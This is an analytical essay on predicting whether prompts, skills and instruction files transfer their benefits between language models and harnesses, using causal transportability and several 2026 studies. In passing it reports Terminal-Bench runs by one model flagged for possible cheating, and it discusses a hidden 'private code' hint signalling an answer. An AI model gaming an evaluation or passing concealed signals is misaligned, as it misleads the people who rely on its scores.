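A developer about to switch models wants to know how much an instruction file will help the new model before relying on it. Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply the results of a trial in one city to another, and *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives conditions under which they can. A causal effect is *transportable* if the original experiment, combined with observations of the new population, determines the effect there.

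The first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. Age is an *effect modifier*, meaning that the treatment works differently at different ages. Suppose the treatment adds 10 points to a health score for older people and 2 points for younger people. If half of the people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 6 points. If three quarters of the people in New York are older, the predicted effect there is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points. This prediction can be made without a trial in New York, but it depends on the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

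A text's gain is also a causal effect. A reader's attempts at individual tasks take the place of the people, and a new reader takes the place of the new city. For an original reader *r* and a new reader *r*′:

predicted gain(*t*, *r*′) = Σ gain(*t*, *r*, *z*) × share(*r*′, *z*)

The sum is over types of attempt, *z*. The first factor is the original reader's average gain on attempts of type *z*, and the second is the proportion of the new reader's attempts that are of type *z*. If the proportions are the same for both readers, the gain carries over without adjustment.

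For a reader, the main modifiers are:

- prior knowledge, or whether the reader already knows what the text says
- ability to follow the text, which includes parsing it and carrying out its steps
- output format, or how often the reader breaks the format rules without a reminder
- tools and surrounding software, such as the commands available and the number of steps allowed

Pearl and Bareinboim warn against reweighting by a variable that only correlates with the variable that actually modifies the effect. If researchers reweight by language skill because they did not record age, their prediction can fail, since New Yorkers may be older than Los Angeles residents with the same skill level. A reader's score without the text is a similar proxy, because two readers can both miss 60 tasks out of 100, one through ignorance and the other through malformed output.

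*Branch2Skill* (2026) developed skills with GPT-5.4 and gave them to two other models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On spreadsheet tasks, the two models had similar scores without the skill (41.8% and 36.1%), but GPT-5.5 gained 31.8 points and GPT-5.4-mini only 10.7. On mathematics, GPT-5.4-mini started much lower than GPT-5.5 (14.7% against 37.6%) and gained slightly more (21.6 points against 18.9). This may be partly because GPT-5.4-mini had more missed questions to correct, but the spreadsheet results suggest that the models also differed in how well they could use the skill.

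A text can also change a modifier. For instance, the small-model skills of Tang and colleagues could make Gemini-3.5-Flash run out of steps, so how often it runs out without a skill is a poor guide to how often it will with one. In such cases, the experimenter has to run at least a small trial and take the proportions from the new reader's attempts with the text.

The formula can't identify the modifiers. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the analyst already knows where the two populations may differ. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) makes the similar point that the same past results can be consistent with either benefit or harm on a new task. A calculator skill may help with converting the units of a medical quantity but not with defining it, although both questions are on the same topic. General similarity between readers is not a safe substitute for named modifiers either, since it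 did not predict how well retrieved documents would transfer in Zhou's experiment.

### Four predictions

The information-theoretic account leads to the first prediction below, and the counterfactual tests lead to the other three.

| Prediction | Condition | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact helps readers that lack it and can parse it | The task needs the fact, and the reader answers direct questions about it only when it has the text | Readers that meet the condition gain no more than readers that already knew the fact |
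| Gains that survive paraphrase transfer better than gains that do not | Several paraphrases keep the meaning, including exact names and numbers | Across many texts, the fraction of the gain that survives paraphrase does not predict the transferable share |
| Format advice helps only where the interface matches | The new reader faces the same format rules and breaks them without the advice | The advice helps just as much where the software already enforces the format |
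| A gain that a repair removes transfers only to readers with the same defect | The defect shows up without the text | Equally knowledgeable readers without the defect gain as much |

Some results fit the first prediction. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) developed skills with Claude Opus 4.6 for SkillsBench, where some tasks depend on requirements found only in the skill. The skills raised Opus's score by 40.5 points and the scores of six other models by about 35 to 44. We would expect such even gains if all seven models lacked mostly the same information, but a proper test would have checked what information each model had before it received the skills.

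*Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) is relevant to the format prediction. In function calling, a model must write its request to a tool in an exact form. Short prompts about format or naming sometimes helped more than the full skill, although versions with only the content still affected weaker models. On MATH-500, the skills corrected about as many answers as they made wrong, which is what chance alone would produce.

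The paraphrase prediction has the least evidence. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the most transferable machine-made prompts depend less on word order. This is consistent with the prediction, but a direct test would take a large set of texts and measure, for each one, how much of its gain survives paraphrase and how much carries over to a new reader.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a private code, such as a hint that ends with a full stop only when the answer is A. Under the counterfactual account, the gain from the code should not carry over to a new reader, because a paraphrase removes the code. Under the information-theoretic account, the gain should carry over fully if the family of readers includes one trained on the writer's messages. The counterfactual prediction is right for a model with fixed weights that has never seen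 the code, and the information-theoretic prediction is right for a model that will train on many of the writer's hints.

They can also disagree about an exact string, such as a file path. If a paraphrase changes the path, the gain disappears, which suggests that the gain depends on wording and will transfer poorly. But any reader that needs the path can use it, as the information-theoretic account predicts. The paraphrase is at fault because it changed the content. To avoid this error, an experimenter must judge which words are part of the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that no experimenter can entirely escape such judgements, because every change to a prompt combines the variable of interest with the particular words that express it. It suggests, among other remedies, varying the wording and checking that the effect is stable.

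When a gain comes from a flaw that every current reader shares, usable information and the repair test both predict that it will carry over to other current readers, but they differ about the next model. Usable information includes gains from a flaw that the whole family shares, and the measure doesn't show that such a gain will end. The repair test predicts that the gain will disappear when a developer fixes the flaw. For example, repeating the prompt helped many models but rarely helped once the same models reasoned step by step.

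By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal reader never does worse with a full text than with a degraded version of it. But a real reader may do better without some details, which an experiment can show by deleting them.

### One model in two harnesses

*SkillOpt* isolates the effect of the surrounding software. It kept the model, GPT-5.5, the same and moved skills between two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code:

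| Task | Skill developed in | Gain there | Gain in the other harness | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Codex | +57.5 | +59.7 | 104% |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Code | +58.3 | +43.6 | 75% |
| Mathematics | Codex | +43.2 | +1.6 | 4% |
| Mathematics | Claude Code | +15.7 | +12.8 | 82% |

Transfer to a new harness was worst on multiple-choice mathematics, although we might expect it to be worst on spreadsheet work, which relies heavily on tools. The Codex skill must have contained something that worked only in Codex, but we cannot tell what from these figures. A developer therefore has to test the harness as well as the model, even for tasks that seem to need few tools.

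*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) also reports the results of exchanging skills between two models and, separately, between Claude Code and Codex. The transferred skills helped in both cases, but less than skills developed in the receiving configuration.

### Prompts moved between models

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a company replaces a model but keeps its prompt. It measures the damage as the gap between the new model's score with the old prompt and its score with the best prompt found for it. This gap is different from the gain lost in the switch. If a prompt adds 10 points for both models, its transferable share is 100%, but the gap is still 5 points if the best prompt found for the new model adds 15.

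One of their tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They optimised a prompt for o4-mini and gave it to o3, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, first unchanged and then in a version adapted to each model. For GPT-4o, the adapted prompt scored only about 2.5% higher, in relative terms, than the unchanged one. The table shows the scores of the other models:

| Model | Default prompt | o4-mini's prompt | Adapted prompt |
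|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 38.6% | 42.2% | |
| o3 | 32.0% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

With the unchanged prompt, o4-mini scored 3.6 points higher than with the default prompt, and o3 and Llama scored an average of 1.2 points higher, so the transferable share for those two models is 33%. This share is very uncertain because the gains amount to 18 tasks for o4-mini, 7 for o3 and 5 for Llama. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, GPT-4o solved three more tasks with a prompt optimised for it, but o3 did not improve with the same prompt.

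To adapt a prompt, GPT-5 compared prompts optimised for the old and new models on 54 practice tasks, summarised how they differed, and rewrote the prompt accordingly. For o3, the adapted prompt scored 12.6 points higher than the unchanged one. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 27.39%, but they divided by the adapted prompt's score. Their own formula divides by the unchanged prompt's score, which gives 37.7%.

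An adapted prompt for o3 on simpler coding problems includes both a format rule (return only source code) and advice about the task (handle empty inputs and duplicates). The improvement therefore does not show that only the format needed to change. Adaptation can also reduce performance. In a system of four cooperating agents, when only the planning agent switched to Llama, the system solved 92.1% of problems with the unchanged prompt and 87.2% with the adapted one.

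Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, separated the parts of a prompt more carefully. Their models extracted details such as a laptop's screen size from a dataset of 128,000 product records. They divided each prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output, and the interface, which covers matters such as the model's own chat format. An automated search then rewrote the last two parts for each new model and left the meaning untouched. The scores are F1, which here combines the accuracy of the extracted values with the proportion of correct values found:

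| Model | Old prompt reused | Structure and interface rewritten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | +1.45 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | +1.44 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | +0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | +0.56 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92 | 77.49 | +0.57 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.23. Prompts that experts wrote for Nova Lite scored 76.61, almost the same as the automated version. For the two Claude models, the rewritten prompts more than tripled the cost per record, from 5.1 to 16.2 cents.

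Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that task directives transfer reliably, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting need adapting. The table supports the claim about adapting, because rewriting only those rules helped every model, though not by much. The claim about directives is untested, because every prompt contained the same ones, so the experiment cannot show what they added for any model. A test would remove or falsify the directives on both the old and the new model and compare how much performance drops on each.

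### A frozen profile on four models

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *StateM*, developed a *control profile*, a set of instructions and checks that guides an agent through the phases of a task and can stop it from moving on too early. They developed the profile with GPT-5.5 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, then gave it unchanged to three other models:

| Model | Without the profile | With the profile | Gain | Transferable share |
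|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original) | 83.1% | 92.1% | +9.0 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.9% | 95.3% | +10.4 | 116% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 85.4% | +8.7 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7% | 82.0% | −0.7 | −8% |

DeepSeek started within half a point of GPT-5.5 and was tested on the same tasks with the same grader, so neither room for improvement nor the grading rules can explain the difference. Switching to another company's model changed several factors that might affect the gain, and the experiment did not measure them separately. Qin and colleagues then kept the profile's structure and revised its specific practices for DeepSeek. The revision cost about $37 and raised the score to 88.1%.

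The scores without the profile are published results, not new runs under matched conditions. Sol's 95.3% includes nine runs that reviewers flagged for possible cheating, and counting those as failures lowers it to 93.3%. Neither problem is likely to explain the difference between gains of about 9 points and no gain.

A more important limitation is that Qin and colleagues developed and tested the profile on the same tasks, so it could transfer lessons about the test. In the DNA tasks, for example, the grader requires the left-most valid position for an insertion, but the instructions don't mention this. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated feedback can put such conventions into the profile. By the first prediction, a profile that states such a convention should help any model that can follow it, including DeepSeek. If the profile did contain such conventions, DeepSeek may have gained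 from them and lost as much elsewhere, and a net score would not show this.

Qin and colleagues also tested Luna on BusinessBench, with a separate profile for each of six kinds of business task. On new tasks of the same kinds, the average score rose by only 0.55 points. It rose by 10.0 points on two kinds, budget approval and machine operation, but scores on two others fell in the first evaluation. The researchers suggest that a profile helps when its checks match the steps at which that kind of work tends to fail. They describe the comparison on budget approval and machine operation as exploratory, so their explanation still needs to be tested by using it to predict which new kinds of task will benefit.

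Belikova and colleagues found that gains also depend on the kind of work. A skill for handling PDF files raised scores by 11.7 and 6.2 points in the two job roles they developed it for, but skills from one role lowered scores in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A gain that would carry over to a new reader on the same tasks can therefore disappear if that reader is also doing a different job.

### From simulated readers to people

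Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, tested whether articles selected with simulated readers also teach people. They measured the change in a reader's accuracy on questions about a scientific paper from before to after reading a news article.

An ordinary language model is a poor stand-in for a human reader. On questions asked before and after reading, people were right 35.2% of the time, while a model answering directly was right 91.6% of the time and never answered "I do not know". Telling the model to act as various kinds of student barely helped. To make the simulation more realistic, Soós and colleagues had the model answer from a short, imperfect memory of the article, allowed it to answer "I do not know", and sampled its answer from stated probabilities. This lowered its accuracy to 39.1%.

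They then trained a writer model on articles that had produced a positive gain in the simulated readers. People read its articles and those of a strong baseline system on 20 topics, for a total of 640 readings:

| Measure | Baseline | Trained writer | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | |
| Accuracy after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
| Gain in points | 44.6 | 45.7 | 0.695 |
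| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |

Normalised gain divides each gain by the largest gain the reader could have made. The trained writer did better on this measure, but the ordinary gain shows no clear difference, partly because the trained writer's readers knew slightly more at the start. The simulation correctly predicted which system would have the higher normalised gain, but it predicted the gains on individual topics poorly.

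The experiment also does not show that the simulated readers caused the improvement. The baseline had no comparable training, so training on any set of good articles might have helped as much. Testing a third writer, trained on unfiltered articles, would separate the two explanations. Soós and colleagues compared writers trained on filtered and unfiltered articles only on simulated readers, where filtering raised the average gain from 0.149 to 0.168.

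Their examples of better articles fit the first prediction. The trained writer more often kept negative findings, stated numerical conclusions explicitly and explained mechanisms, and a person can use all of these without sharing a model's habits.

### Judging one text before deployment

Suppose a company has an instruction file for its budget workbooks. The file states that the financial year starts in April, tells the reader to recalculate before saving, and recommends single-line commands. The file raised reader A's score by 24 points during development, and the company wants to use it with reader B.

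To remove selection noise, the company first measures A again on 600 new tasks and finds a gain of 20 points. Five paraphrases of A give an average gain of 19 points, so the benefit depends little on the exact wording.

Next, it lists the likely modifiers and checks both readers without the file. Neither knows when the financial year starts. B's software recalculates workbooks automatically, and B rarely makes the command errors that A makes. The company sorts each attempt into the first row that applies:

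| Type of attempt | A's gain | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the April date, which the reader does not know | +40 | 30% | 30% |
| Fails unless the reader recalculates | +25 | 20% | 0% |
| Runs into a command error | +15 | 20% | 2% |
| None of these | 0 | 30% | 68% |

The gains and shares give 12 + 5 + 3 = 20 points for A and 12 + 0.3, or about 12 points, for B. The company writes down its prediction for B before testing it, and adds that a gain near zero on the first type of attempt would refute the claim that the date transfers.

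It then runs B on 600 new tasks without the file, with it, and with an unrelated file of the same length. B gains only 4 points from the instruction file, a shortfall too large to be due to chance. It gains 40 points on tasks that need the April date, as predicted, but loses 12 on tasks in the last row. The unrelated file has no effect, so the extra length is not the cause. B's records show that with the instruction file, it wrote single-line commands instead of its usual complete scripts. A had no better method to lose, so its results did not reveal this modifier.

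The company deletes the advice about commands from B's copy and tests the shorter file on another new set of tasks. The gain is now 12 points, so B gets the shorter file and A keeps the original. The instruction to recalculate stays in both copies because B will need it if the company moves B to software that does not recalculate automatically.
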